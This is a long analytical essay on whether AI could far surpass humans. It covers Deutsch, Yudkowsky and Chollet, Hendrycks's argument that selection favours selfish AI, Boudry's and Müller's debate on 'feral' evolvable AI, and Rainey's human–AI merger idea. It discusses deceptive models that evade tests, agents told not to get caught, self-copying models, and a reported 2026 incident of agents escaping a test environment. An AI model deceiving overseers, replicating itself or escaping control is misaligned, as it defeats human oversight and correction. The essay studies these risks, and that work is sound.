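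The best defense of Deutsch's view is that chimpanzees don't explain anything, whereas humans have explained atoms and galaxies, which had no bearing on their ancestors' survival. If human understanding extends that far, it would be strange for it to stop just beyond what we have already reached. This is a good reason to expect people to understand much more than they do now, but it is weaker evidence that they can understand *everything*, because anything we have explained must be something we could explain.

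Deutsch extends the argument to machines. He guesses that every true AI would be a person, "a general-purpose explainer", and tentatively assumes that there are no higher levels. In a more recent exchange, covered in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking mainly consists of choosing motivations rather than turning prompts into output. A system could outperform people at almost every task and still not meet this demanding definition, in which case his argument that AI would be our equal wouldn't apply to it.

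### Could there be a threshold that nobody can name?

People would probably struggle to name a third zero-to-one difference to set beside language and technology, but a being below a threshold couldn't be expected to describe what lies above it. If a chimpanzee could tell us what a much cleverer animal would be able to do, it might mention finding more fruit and winning more fights, but it wouldn't mention algebra.

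So our failure to name a further threshold is weak evidence that none exists. To take invented numbers, suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a further threshold exists, and that if one did, people would fail to name it 90% of the time. Their failure should then lower your estimate only to about 47%.

Hanson and Deutsch can reply that, unlike a chimpanzee, they have a theory of computation to rely on, and that humans have already crossed the one important threshold in it. This is the best defence of Vinding's position, and it makes the failure to find another threshold stronger evidence that there isn't one. Damien Sullivan, another contributor to the 1998 comments, argues that a fast computer and a slow one differ much less than any computer and a wristwatch, and he sees no reason to believe in a difference of the second kind above humans. However, the theory concerns what machines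 can compute with unlimited time and memory, so it leaves open whether some new way of organising a mind with limited time and memory would make as much practical difference as language did.

One candidate is Yudkowsky's example of copying a skill directly from one mind to another. Another comes from Vinge, who wondered what would happen when minds could merge pieces of themselves, or grow and shrink as needed.

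If Vinding said that copying a skill is just a faster kind of teaching, someone could equally say that language is just a richer kind of animal call, and so not a zero-to-one difference either. Almost any new ability can look like a step from zero or an extension of an old one, depending on how narrowly or broadly we describe it. To find out whether a new ability matters as much as language, we have to look at what it lets its owners do.

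### A limit on evolution and a limit on design

James Miles (2024) draws on the biology of group living to make a different argument for a ceiling on intelligence. In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, published in the magazine Philosophy Now, he points out that language is the last of the major transitions on Maynard Smith's list and argues that no later transition will produce greater intelligence.

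Miles describes two ceilings on intelligence. On this account, the first keeps most animals at a fairly low level because intelligence undermines the large groups it would need to develop further. Clever animals are better at cheating each other, and cheating is easier to contain in small groups. Baboons usually live in groups of at most a couple of hundred, and chimpanzees rarely in groups of more than a hundred. But advanced thought needs a large society in which people can specialise, write things down and teach the next generation.

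Miles considers several explanations for how humans got past this ceiling but doesn't settle on one. Once humans were past it, shared ideas held their groups together, and people could form nations with millions of strangers. He argues that natural selection then had nothing left to act on, so it stopped making people cleverer. He concludes that intelligent aliens would also have an average IQ of around 100, however old their civilisation was.

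The second ceiling depends on natural selection stopping once culture takes over, but there is good evidence that it didn't. For example, the ability to digest milk in adulthood spread through several populations after they began keeping dairy animals. Culture had changed which genes were useful, and it could have done the same for genes that affect thinking. Cooking, for instance, may have helped select for larger brains. Language comes last on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list partly because it was the most recent transition they recognised when they were writing in 1995.

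Even if Miles were right about evolution, a limit on what natural selection rewards wouldn't limit what engineers can build. Yudkowsky's example of the wheel applies here too, and in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) he adds that no animal has steel bones, but people build skyscrapers. Miles says only that humans are the smartest beings that can arise "naturally". He worries that AI would lack compassion, and he doesn't rely on it staying at the human level.

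Someone who still believes in a ceiling could answer that human engineers' own limits restrict what they can design. This is a better argument, but people can build things that surpass them as long as they can recognise success. The programmers who wrote the first chess program to beat the world champion couldn't have beaten him themselves, but they could tell who had won, which was enough to let them improve the program. Improvement is harder when nobody can tell whether a new idea is good until long afterwards. Vinding can accept this whole reply to Miles, because his own claim concerns steps that humanity has already taken and doesn't depend on brains having a biological limit.

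### Chollet and Yudkowsky on brains and civilisation

Perhaps the best-known argument that a better brain wouldn't achieve much by itself comes from the AI researcher François Chollet's 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky's reply quotes much of it. Chollet says that a brain is only one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He gives the example of a gifted person 10,000 years ago, who might have spoken a language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. However good that person's brain was, he argues, it couldn't have produced modern science.

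Chollet adds that if brains mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would gain exceptional power over the world, but they don't. He makes the same argument about building AI. In a passage that Mind Matters quoted in 2018, he observes that billions of human brains have existed and none has designed an intelligence. He thinks civilisation as a whole may eventually design one, but that the resulting AI would be one more contributor to civilisation, no more able than a single person to design something greater than itself.

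Yudkowsky answers mainly by comparing humans with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee is also part of a larger system and limited by its environment, but humans still became far more capable. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but it would be a mistake to infer that no human could reach the Moon. So anyone who argues against superhuman AI has to explain why the same argument doesn't also rule out the human advantage over chimpanzees.

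He also explains why we can learn little from comparing people with each other. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. If the genes are inherited independently, only about one person in a thousand will have all ten. The full set is then too rare for natural selection to favour the separate genes, so any complex mental machinery must be nearly universal within a species. Einstein's brain must therefore have had much the same design as everyone else's, and we can't infer from his achievements what a brain a hundred times as large could do.

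The comparison with chimpanzees refutes Chollet's general claim that dependence on an environment prevents large differences in ability. But it doesn't establish that better brains caused the human advantage, which Chollet and Vinding dispute. Like a chimpanzee, a human without culture can't build a rocket. Building one seems to require both a human brain and human culture. Chimpanzees lack both, so we can't infer from the comparison how much a better brain would add within the civilisation we already have.

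Yudkowsky has better evidence on this point from the board game Go. People had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and he thinks no individual could have reinvented that knowledge and then beaten the best players. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero did both in three days by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky also mentions a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who had coordinated online with the help of four chess masters. He takes this as a sign that human brains combine inefficiently, because they can communicate only through slow speech and writing.

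Chollet could fairly reply that games are unusually favourable cases. AlphaGo Zero always knew who had won, and it could practise millions of times in simulation because it had the complete rules, which nobody has for the human body. Chess is also hard to divide among many people, because each move has to fit a single plan. Work on a rocket is much easier to divide, since one team can build the engines while another builds the fuel tanks.

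Chollet's emphasis on civilisation may also help the other side. If most human intelligence is stored in books, software and the internet, a machine can learn from them too. Yudkowsky asked in 2017 why an AI couldn't "eat the Internet", and developers have since trained language models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. This supports Chollet's view that intelligence depends on what a civilisation has accumulated, but it also means that an AI can start with much of what humanity has written down, unlike a gifted child 10,000 years ago. The remaining question is how far it can go beyond that.

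### Power without a gap in understanding

Even if Hanson and Deutsch are right that people could eventually understand any idea an AI had, the AI could still become far more powerful than people. Sullivan believes that all thinking beings can understand the same things, but he allows that beings who think a thousand times faster than humans might "swamp us all". He compares this to isolated hunter-gatherers meeting an industrial society. The hunter-gatherers have the same kind of brain, and their children could learn engineering, but this doesn't protect them from people who already have guns.

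Miles agrees that such gaps are possible, since he says aliens with ordinary human intelligence might have far more advanced technology than ours. Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner. Someone in 1517 couldn't have told from the plans that it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. A good teacher could have explained it, but a rival may not explain a new technology before using it.

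The best reply is that being able to understand a rival is a kind of power. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s. Japan then studied foreign industry and weapons, built a modern navy, and defeated Russia in 1905. Chimpanzees could never respond to humans like this, so Vinding is right that people would be in a much better position against AI than chimpanzees are against humans.

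However, Japan had half a century to catch up. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human would do fifty years of thinking in about 18 days. It would still have to wait for factories and experiments, but people might have much less time to learn from it than Japan had. Vinding argues from what economists know about growth that a single AI is unlikely to pull away from the rest of the world so suddenly. If he is right, people would have time to use their ability to understand, whether or not there is another threshold above them.

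## The case that AI could itself evolve by natural selection

Vinge and Vinding disagree about how capable AI could become. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry about AI systems that copy themselves with small differences, so that the versions that spread best become the most common. AI might need much less capability for this to happen.

### Hendrycks on competition and selfishness

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw on an earlier argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which match the variation, inheritance and selection in the antibiotic example. Hendrycks thinks AI will easily meet all three because people will want different agents for different jobs, developers will base new agents on old ones, and companies will copy whatever works.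 Web browsers already change this way. People stopped using Internet Explorer, and Microsoft moved to a browser built on the same technology as its rival Chrome.

He then argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps something spread at the expense of others, whether or not it is intentional. For example, lions often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, so a gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon die out.

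Hendrycks imagines some companies telling their AI agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and competitors will adopt it or lose business. Lawbreaking agents could become common this way even if hardly anybody wanted them to. A few developers who built altruistic agents wouldn't prevent this, because the other agents would outcompete theirs. He adds that several generations of AI could pass within minutes, so this could happen quickly.

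Hendrycks cites the Price equation to show that none of this depends on biology. The equation describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If copies are exactly like their originals, the change is Cov(w, z)/w̄, where z is the trait's value, w is the number of copies each individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose five agents never bend rules (z = 0) and leave one copy each, while five others always do (z = 1) and leave three copies each. The covariance is 0.5 and w̄ is 2, so the average of z rises by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75.

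The equation gives the same result whether the rule-benders copied themselves or a manager copied them. If customers preferred law-abiding agents, we could swap the numbers of copies, and the average would fall to 0.25. So we can use the equation to calculate how fast a trait will spread once we know which agents leave more copies, but not to show that the selfish ones will.

### Dogs, cats and Darwinian spaces

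In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Many breeds became meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" broadly enough to include dog breeding when he argues that AI will undergo it, but means blind selection, with nobody choosing, when he predicts that AI will be selfish.

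They describe the difference using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", in which populations can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. One is how faithfully individuals are copied. Another is how much their success depends on their own features rather than luck. A third is whether small changes in design usually make small differences to success, since a population can't improve gradually if nearly every change is disastrous. Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic are close to the ideal case. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they copy themselves without variation.

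On this picture, AI development is some way from the ideal case. Companies borrow ideas from their competitors, so AI lineages are heavily mixed. Engineers can also replace a whole design at once. Most importantly for Boudry and Friederich, engineers choose what to keep with some idea of what they want.

Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats barely qualify, because most of them choose their own mates. Today's AI systems do qualify, since GPT-4, for example, didn't produce GPT-5 by releasing slightly different copies of itself to compete with other models. Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, because an army could breed them to be as lethal as possible, just as people have bred vicious dogs.

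AI would go feral if it started copying itself without human supervision. It would then evolve by blind selection if the copies had heritable differences that affected how well they competed for resources such as computing time or money. Boudry and Friederich agree that many generations of this could produce the selfish, dominating systems Hendrycks fears.

Hendrycks could say that breeders who have to compete with each other aren't really free to choose. Boudry and Friederich answer with the history of aviation, which became much safer in a competitive market. Passengers wanted safe flights, regulators set standards, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. But a plane crash is hard to hide, and the airline's own customers are among the victims. If a company's AI agent quietly breaks the law, the company may profit while somebody else suffers, perhaps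 without knowing whom to blame. Competition favours safety when unsafe products cost their makers money, and for AI this depends a lot on whether the harm is detected and the company is held liable.

Biologists also disagree about whether domestication means human control. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, argue that domestic species came from more varied interactions with people than a definition based on human control allows. Boudry and Friederich can still use the word to mean control over reproduction, but they can't assume that people had that control throughout the history of every domestic animal.

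### How AI could become evolvable

Müller and colleagues make almost the same distinction. In their breeder scenario, humans decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. This includes existing methods in which programmers generate many versions of a prompt or program and keep the best. In their ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the goal, and whatever spreads in an open environment becomes common.

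Their most vivid example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago, in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Ray wrote the first program, which was 80 instructions long, but did not design what evolved from it. Soon there were parasites only 45 instructions long, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* recounts that the hosts then evolved resistance, other programs began to exploit the parasites, and cheats invaded groups of cooperators.

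A modern AI system needn't copy its whole model to evolve. Developers often change a model's behaviour with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, or merge two models into one. People share adapters and merged models, modify them and share them again. Prompts and stored memories can also spread separately from the model. Müller and colleagues treat these pieces as a kind of genetic material.

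They give several reasons why such evolution could be faster than biological evolution. One is that inheritance could be Lamarckian, since an AI system that found a better way of working could write it into the version that gets copied.

Variation could also be less wasteful. Most mutations do nothing useful, but a language model might work out what a program lacked and write it. If one random change in a million helped, and one of the model's proposals in a hundred did, the model would need 10,000 times fewer attempts to find an improvement. (These numbers are invented.)

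Finally, AI systems could take ready-made parts from elsewhere. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares bacteria picking up resistance genes from unrelated species to a model finding and adding the code it needs. The public internet contains a huge supply of working code.

Natural selection can act on variants however they arise, although Boudry and Friederich say that borrowed parts and directed changes make evolution less Darwinian. Bacteria that swap genes still evolve resistance, often faster. An AI that designed its variants intelligently would likewise still be under blind selection if nobody controlled which ones survived. Boudry and Friederich also say that guiding selection matters more than guiding variation. So borrowed parts and directed changes make AI evolution easier to steer while humans choose which variants survive, but would make it more dangerous if humans stopped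 choosing.

Müller and colleagues acknowledge that AI doesn't maintain itself, since people still supply the electricity, repairs and hardware, and that developers' rules about deployment still prevent open-ended evolution. But they think AI shows early signs of a major transition in Szathmáry's sense, and they call the possible outcome "Life 2.0".

### Breeding for test scores

Müller and colleagues think that even the breeder scenario could go wrong. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at escaping. But AI developers mostly breed for higher scores on benchmarks, which test abilities such as reasoning and programming. A system could also use these abilities to deceive people or escape. So breeding for benchmark performance may select against controllability, even if every developer would prefer a controllable system.

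In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that the desire to survive or dominate doesn't come with intelligence. Somebody has to program it, or many generations of blind selection have to produce it. His example is chess computers, which people have been improving for decades. They now easily beat every grandmaster, but they are no harder to control than they used to be.

Chess programs are a convenient example for Boudry because all their skill concerns the board. Making a program better at chess teaches it nothing about the people who might switch it off, but making an agent better at programming and planning may well teach it something about them. Still, Boudry is right that being able to escape is different from tending to escape. Breeding for test scores makes a system more able to escape, but Müller and colleagues need a further reason to expect that it will tend to.

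Developers can also select for obedience and ability together. Shepherds did this with sheepdogs, which have to be clever enough to outmanoeuvre sheep and still stop at a whistle. Whether it will work for AI depends on whether developers can tell an obedient system from one that obeys only in tests.

### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry made a shorter version of his case in a commentary in PNAS, which had published *Evolvable AI*. That paper's authors replied in July.

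Müller and colleagues expect evaluation of complex systems to be "phenotypic", meaning that developers can only watch what a system does because they don't understand how it works inside. Such tests can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a system does something disastrous in one of every million tasks, on average. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 99% chance of seeing no disaster. If customers then give it 100 million tasks, we should expect about a hundred disasters.

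Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders always worked like this, choosing animals by how they looked and behaved while knowing nothing about DNA. That is true, but it sometimes went badly, and Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous. A bad potato variety usually does limited damage before people stop planting it, while a company can put the same faulty AI system on millions of computers in a day. The precedent is therefore reassuring only if people can withdraw a faulty system in time.

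They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think a deceptive AI system could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire further abilities, including the ability to replicate with inherited variation. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive, because they learned from text written by people who deceive. A moth with misleading wing markings doesn't intend to deceive either, but its genes spread if the deception works. He says the future copies of a deployed language model don't depend on whether it fools anyone.

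This is hard to reconcile with his other argument, that AI companies retrain deceptive models and so select against deception. If companies do this, a model's chance of having successors *does* depend on whether anyone catches it. Suppose a company has 1,000 variants, of which 100 deceive people, and its test catches 90 of those. It keeps the other 910, of which 10 are deceptive. The share of deceivers has fallen from 10% to about 1%, which supports Boudry. But the remaining ten are the ones this test misses, and running it again may not remove any of them. The company has to keep inventing better tests, and this problem can arise even if none of the variants has a selfish motive.

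The dispute about who controls selection is harder to settle. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy and alter them. In passages of *Evolvable AI* that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say selection is then more like ecology than farming, because so many users and competitors shape what succeeds. Boudry answers that thousands of uncoordinated people also bred the medieval crop varieties. He expects that people who want different things would likewise produce many kinds of AI rather than one selfish kind.

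However, users with different tastes can still push in one direction by accident. If a thousand hobbyists each share the adapters they like best, some will favor jokes and others legal advice, and those preferences will roughly cancel out. But an adapter that makes people want to keep using it will have an advantage with all of them, although none of them was looking for a habit they couldn't break. Boudry would compare this to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive for profit, but the comparison works less well if nobody planned the effect. Darwin called the intermediate case, between deliberate breeding and natural selection, "unconscious selection", and much of what happens to freely shared models may belong there.

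Müller and colleagues cite reports of models copying themselves in tests as evidence that the danger is close. Under Boudry and Friederich's definition, one copy outside human control would be a first step towards going feral, but evolution would also need many generations of copies that inherit differences. In a similar case in July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A commenter on Boudry's second essay thinks this incident erases the boundary between domesticated and feral AI. It shows that AI agents can act outside human control, but they could do that without evolving.

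*Evolvable AI* also asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had spread among wild animals for a very long time, while AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues reply that they meant that people knew the routes by which new animal diseases reach humans and could have restricted those routes with stricter rules. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes. His original objection still holds, since AI has no comparable history of selection for spreading. But AI might need less of that history if it could borrow code from programs that already spread well.

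Müller and colleagues think the stakes justify acting before the science is settled. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry replies that caution can also do harm, and blames opposition to nuclear power for many deaths from air pollution. He nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides are closer on policy than on how soon they expect trouble.

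Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, try to make the disagreement measurable. They propose that regulators check an AI system, including its tools and memory, for five things: whether it can create new instances of itself, whether changes persist from one instance to the next, whether it can produce variants, whether anything selects among them, and whether it has access to the outside world. Developers would keep records of each system's ancestry and couldn't release one that obtained cloud computing or deployed itself without supervision.

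Checking for these five properties is more useful than asking whether AI is "feral", because a regulator can inspect a system for each one. But Rana and Singh don't say how much of each property is too much. They also count benchmarks and evasion as selection pressures, although a developer controls benchmarks and evasion may be outside anyone's control. A carefully supervised breeding programme could therefore have most of the five properties, so regulators would still have to ask who decides what gets copied.

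### Spreading without being cleverer

For Hendrycks, an AI system's fitness is how much it propagates. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his argument, predicts that AIs "will simply be more fit than humans". A system that is fitter in this sense need not be more intelligent. In January 2003, a 376-byte computer worm called Slammer infected about 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes. It didn't evolve, but it spread far faster than people could react.

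Evolution can make a feral program harder to remove without making it any smarter. Suppose the program's population grows tenfold each week and defenders then delete 95% of the copies, so that the population halves every week (10 × 0.05 = 0.5). Now suppose there are a million ordinary copies and one variant that defenders delete only 80% of the time, perhaps because it runs on machines that people rarely check. The variant's numbers double every week (10 × 0.2 = 2). For about ten weeks the defenders seem to be winning, as the total falls from a million to about 2,000. By then half the remaining copies are variants, and the total starts to rise.

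This is why Müller and colleagues insist that control over replication must be complete. Boudry accepts the mechanism but expects an arms race rather than defeat for the defenders. In the example, they could start checking the neglected machines in week eleven. Boudry notes that computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without a real catastrophe, and that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

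Parasites need their hosts, however, so they have an evolutionary reason not to destroy them all. Something that doesn't depend on its victims has no such limit. Müller and colleagues give the example of cyanobacteria, microbes with no intelligence whose photosynthesis filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier forms of life. Feral AI would depend on people, as a parasite depends on its host, while people ran the power stations and replaced broken chips. If machines could do that work themselves, the comparison with parasites would no longer be reassuring, even if each machine was fairly stupid. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that physical robots with only an animal's intelligence might do serious harm if they were numerous and cooperated as ants do.

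So this position could produce a large gap in control over the world with little or no gap in individual cognition. It is less clear whether it could also produce much greater intelligence. Intelligence takes resources in AI, as it does in animals. A large model needs powerful hardware, so a smaller one could run on more machines and might leave more copies, as Tierra's parasites did well by becoming shorter. After nearly four billion years of natural selection, most living things on Earth are still microbes.

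Arms races can instead favour complexity. In Avida, a digital world created after Tierra, competition between hosts and parasites repeatedly led to more complex abilities. AI systems competing against people and each other might gain a lot from better planning. Natural selection could then favour intelligence, as it did in human ancestors, but this would depend on conditions that nobody can yet specify. Even if it happened, it wouldn't imply that the gap between AI and humans would be any particular size.

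Boudry and Friederich think very intelligent AI would escape natural selection altogether, because a system far cleverer than people could design its successors instead of leaving them to blind trial and error. That might be true of a single system with no rivals. But Hendrycks expects many systems, and each could plan its successors carefully without controlling whose successors did best, just as most companies plan their products but can't stop customers buying from someone else. Any great leap in ability would then come mainly from design, as Yudkowsky and Sutton expect, while selection would influence which systems survived to use it, and with which aims. This assumes that AI lineages compete as separate units, whereas Rainey thinks selection may come to act on people and their AI together.

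## The case that AI is part of human evolution and culture

### Two microbes in one cell

About two billion years ago, two microbes began a partnership that produced the complex cells of every animal, plant and fungus. One, an archaeon, gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's genes. The other, a bacterium, became the mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy. Each once lived alone, and early on one may have exploited the other. Now neither can survive without the other, and they reproduce together.

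In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg suggest that people and AI could merge and become parts of one individual, as the nucleus and mitochondria are parts of one cell. Comparing people with AI, as premise 5 does, would then be like asking how far a cell's nucleus has surpassed its mitochondria.

In such a merger, people would supply reproduction and energy, and AI would handle information. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs that Rainey and Hochberg see. AI systems already influence people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education. People train AI, which then changes how people behave. The more people rely on AI for memory and decisions, the harder it may become for them to manage without AI.

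But people also depend on electricity, and nobody thinks they are merging with the power grid into one organism. To merge in the biological sense, people and AI would have to reproduce together.

### Passing AI on to children

In 2023, Rainey explained how this could happen without anyone putting AI into human genes. He imagines a pond in which cells get enough oxygen only at the surface, where they can cling to reeds and grow into mats. Each mat starts from a single cell and eventually collapses under its own weight. If a cell from another mat then settles on the empty reed, it grows into a new mat that resembles the one it came from and is in effect its offspring. Mats that last longer leave more offspring, so natural selection acts on whole mats. The cells have evolved no means of reproducing as a group, but the reeds make it possible for the mats to reproduce. Rainey calls this "ecological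 scaffolding".

A law could do for people and AI what the reeds do, by requiring that every child receive a device containing what the parents' AI had learned from living with them. Pairs of person and AI would then vary, have offspring and pass on their traits. If some pairs left more children because of how the person and AI worked together, selection would act on the pairs. Rainey expects this to make the partners more dependent on each other, until they no longer needed the law to keep them together. He notes that parents already hand down phones with their apps and information still on them.

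One objection is that people have handed down hammers for much longer. Rainey replies that a hammer hardly learns from its owner, whereas AI can learn, respond and prompt people to act, so people and AI could adapt to each other quickly. This difference is real, but it concerns how fast the partners would change. The law would make them reproduce together, and a similar law could do the same for people and hammers.

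Selection among families would also be extremely slow. Suppose one way of living with AI led to 10% more children per generation, a huge advantage. It would still take about 48 generations, or 1,200 years, to spread from 1% of families to half of them, and engineers would have redesigned the AI many times by then. So even if such a transition began tomorrow, the evolution of these pairs would explain very little about how capable AI becomes this century.

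### Three ways to merge

By 2026 Rainey had widened the argument in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* to consider transitions in which a lineage produces a new component from within itself and then reproduces together with it. AI would be such a component because people made it, whereas the complex cell began with two partners that had separate ancestors. He describes three routes by which people and AI might come to evolve as a unit.

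One scenario involves persistent AI that never reproduces, such as today's language models, which developers keep retraining. Such a system could affect who does well and even who has children, but only the people would reproduce. Rainey considers an extreme case in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. He thinks this would move towards a transition without completing it, because there would be no line of human–AI offspring.

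This is awkward for the 2025 paper, whose main example is a single AI system spread across the globe that does not replicate. By Rainey's 2026 standard, that system would prepare the way for a new individual but would not be part of one.

In another route, AI lineages copy themselves and evolve, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear, and then form partnerships with people. This route is the closest to the origin of the complex cell. Each partner would start with its own interests, so the partnership would need a way to punish or avoid cheats. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt finds it unclear how people and replicating AI would enter such a process.

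In the remaining route, children inherit AI as part of their development, as in the 2023 proposal. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. Only this route and the one in which AI replicates would create a unit that reproduces as a whole.

AI would not necessarily cooperate with people just because they made it. Rainey's example is transmissible cancer. One kind of tumour spreads among dogs, another among Tasmanian devils, and others among shellfish. The cells in each kind descend from ordinary body cells of an animal that died long ago. They escaped the body's controls, became a separate lineage and have been evolving as parasites ever since.

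Cheats can also become part of the whole. Rainey describes experiments in which mutant microbes that exploited a simple group ended up helping it to reproduce, somewhat as eggs and sperm do for an animal. A mitochondrion is passed on only when its cell divides, whereas a tumour that can move to another dog can outlive its first host. In this respect, an AI system that could copy itself from one user to another would be more like the tumour, and one that only a user's children could inherit would be more like the mitochondrion.

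### Companies that have offspring

Businesses, like families, could reproduce with AI. Rainey points out that businesses vary and compete but don't normally have offspring, and he credits Schönfeldt with ideas on this. Suppose a chain of clinics put its routines, training and decisions into software. It could open a clinic in a new town by copying the software and hiring staff, and the new clinic would closely resemble the existing ones. If every clinic founded another every two years, one clinic would become 1,024 in twenty years.

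This is much faster than selection among families, so it is the most plausible version of Rainey's argument for the near future. It may also be less new than it sounds, because fast-food chains already use thick manuals to copy their routines from place to place, and most people see that as ordinary business. AI could make the copies more faithful and take over decisions that a manual leaves to the manager. Rainey expects companies of this kind to choose, train and keep employees according to how well they follow the AI's routines.

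Nobody has yet observed a human–AI unit that reproduces and evolves. In 2023 Rainey called transitions of this kind "likely", but the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says that his latest paper sets out what would have to be true for people to recognise such a transition, and does not predict one.

### What happens to the parts

If Rainey and Hochberg are right, the important gap in capability would be between people joined to AI and people without it. A clinic that relied on AI might treat far more patients than a doctor working alone, just as a complex cell can do things that neither of its ancestors could.

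There could also be a gap between the parts of the new individual. The bacterium that became mitochondria lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. Rainey warns that people could end up in the same position, because natural selection would not favour them for having been there first. Hochberg, in the Max Planck Institute's account of their joint paper, calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since earlier transitions led to more complex and stable forms of life. Both can be right, because the whole can become more complex while some of its parts become simpler.

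*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) notes that cells in animal tissues can no longer survive alone, and that specialised castes of social insects have smaller brains. Among social mammals, brains tend to be smaller where group members are more closely related and divide up the work. The paper's explanation is that an intelligent part is more useful to the whole but also harder to control. For example, a cell that gains a new way to multiply harms the body as cancer, and bee colonies have a similar problem with workers that lay their own eggs.

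Human culture is a partial exception, because people in large societies specialise but haven't become simple parts of a superorganism. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that people belong to several overlapping groups and can move between them, and that institutions use wages, reputation and punishment to direct people who still have aims of their own. Whether people would become simpler in a merger with AI may therefore depend on whether they could leave, for example by resigning from an AI-run company.

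Brains would take many generations to shrink, but people can lose skills within a few years. Suppose someone scores 50 on a test alone and 90 with AI. After years of relying on it, the same person scores 30 alone and still 90 with AI. The gap between the two scores has grown from 40 points to 60, which could easily look like progress even though nobody can do anything new.

In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) replies to Rainey and Hochberg that an evolutionary individual, a unit that reproduces as a whole, need not think as a whole. Shi distinguishes five levels of integration, from tools that people can put down without changing how they think to a system in which a person and an AI jointly maintain memories and reason with them. At the highest level, a person's recollections would change the AI's records, the records would change what the person later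 remembered, and both would use the shared material in many kinds of task. Shi says nobody has established that this happens. A driver may depend on a navigation system without it being part of the driver's mind. So even if people and AI merged into one evolutionary individual, individual cognition could stay much the same, and the main change could be in what people and AI know and control together.

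### Writing, markets and language models

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) reject the comparison between AI and humans for a different reason. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they argue that a large model is a new way for people to use information that others have gathered, rather than a rival mind. They therefore class it with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies.

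Farrell and colleagues think large models condense text and images in a way similar to how market prices condense information. If frost destroys coffee plants in Brazil, the price of coffee rises, and a café owner in Oslo may buy less without ever hearing about the frost. The price reduces what thousands of growers and buyers know to one number, leaving out nearly all the detail. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the people who rated the model's answers during training.

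On this view, people mistake models for agents because stories have always used made-up characters to pass on information, and chatbots are the latest of these characters. Real agents perceive a changing world, revise their picture of it and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues say large models can't do these things, and that more data and computing power won't change that. They cite models' tendency to make things up as a sign that the models have no conception of truth. In May 2026, Farrell and Shalizi repeated the point in *AI as Social Technology*, calling it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

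AI could have large effects even if it is a cultural technology. Farrell and colleagues note that advances in print helped bring about the French Revolution. They begin their history of such technologies with language, which Vinding says did much to put humans so far above chimpanzees. If AI is another such technology, it could open a very large gap in accumulated knowledge and control, but the gap would be between societies that used AI well and those that didn't, rather than between AI and humans.

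A gap like that can close or reverse, because people can copy each other's technology. Gunpowder reached Europe from China, and by the 1840s British warships were using it to attack Chinese ports. A gap could also open within a society. Farrell and colleagues worry that the few companies that own the large models will keep much of the benefit, at the expense of the people whose writing made the models possible.

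### What people can learn from machines

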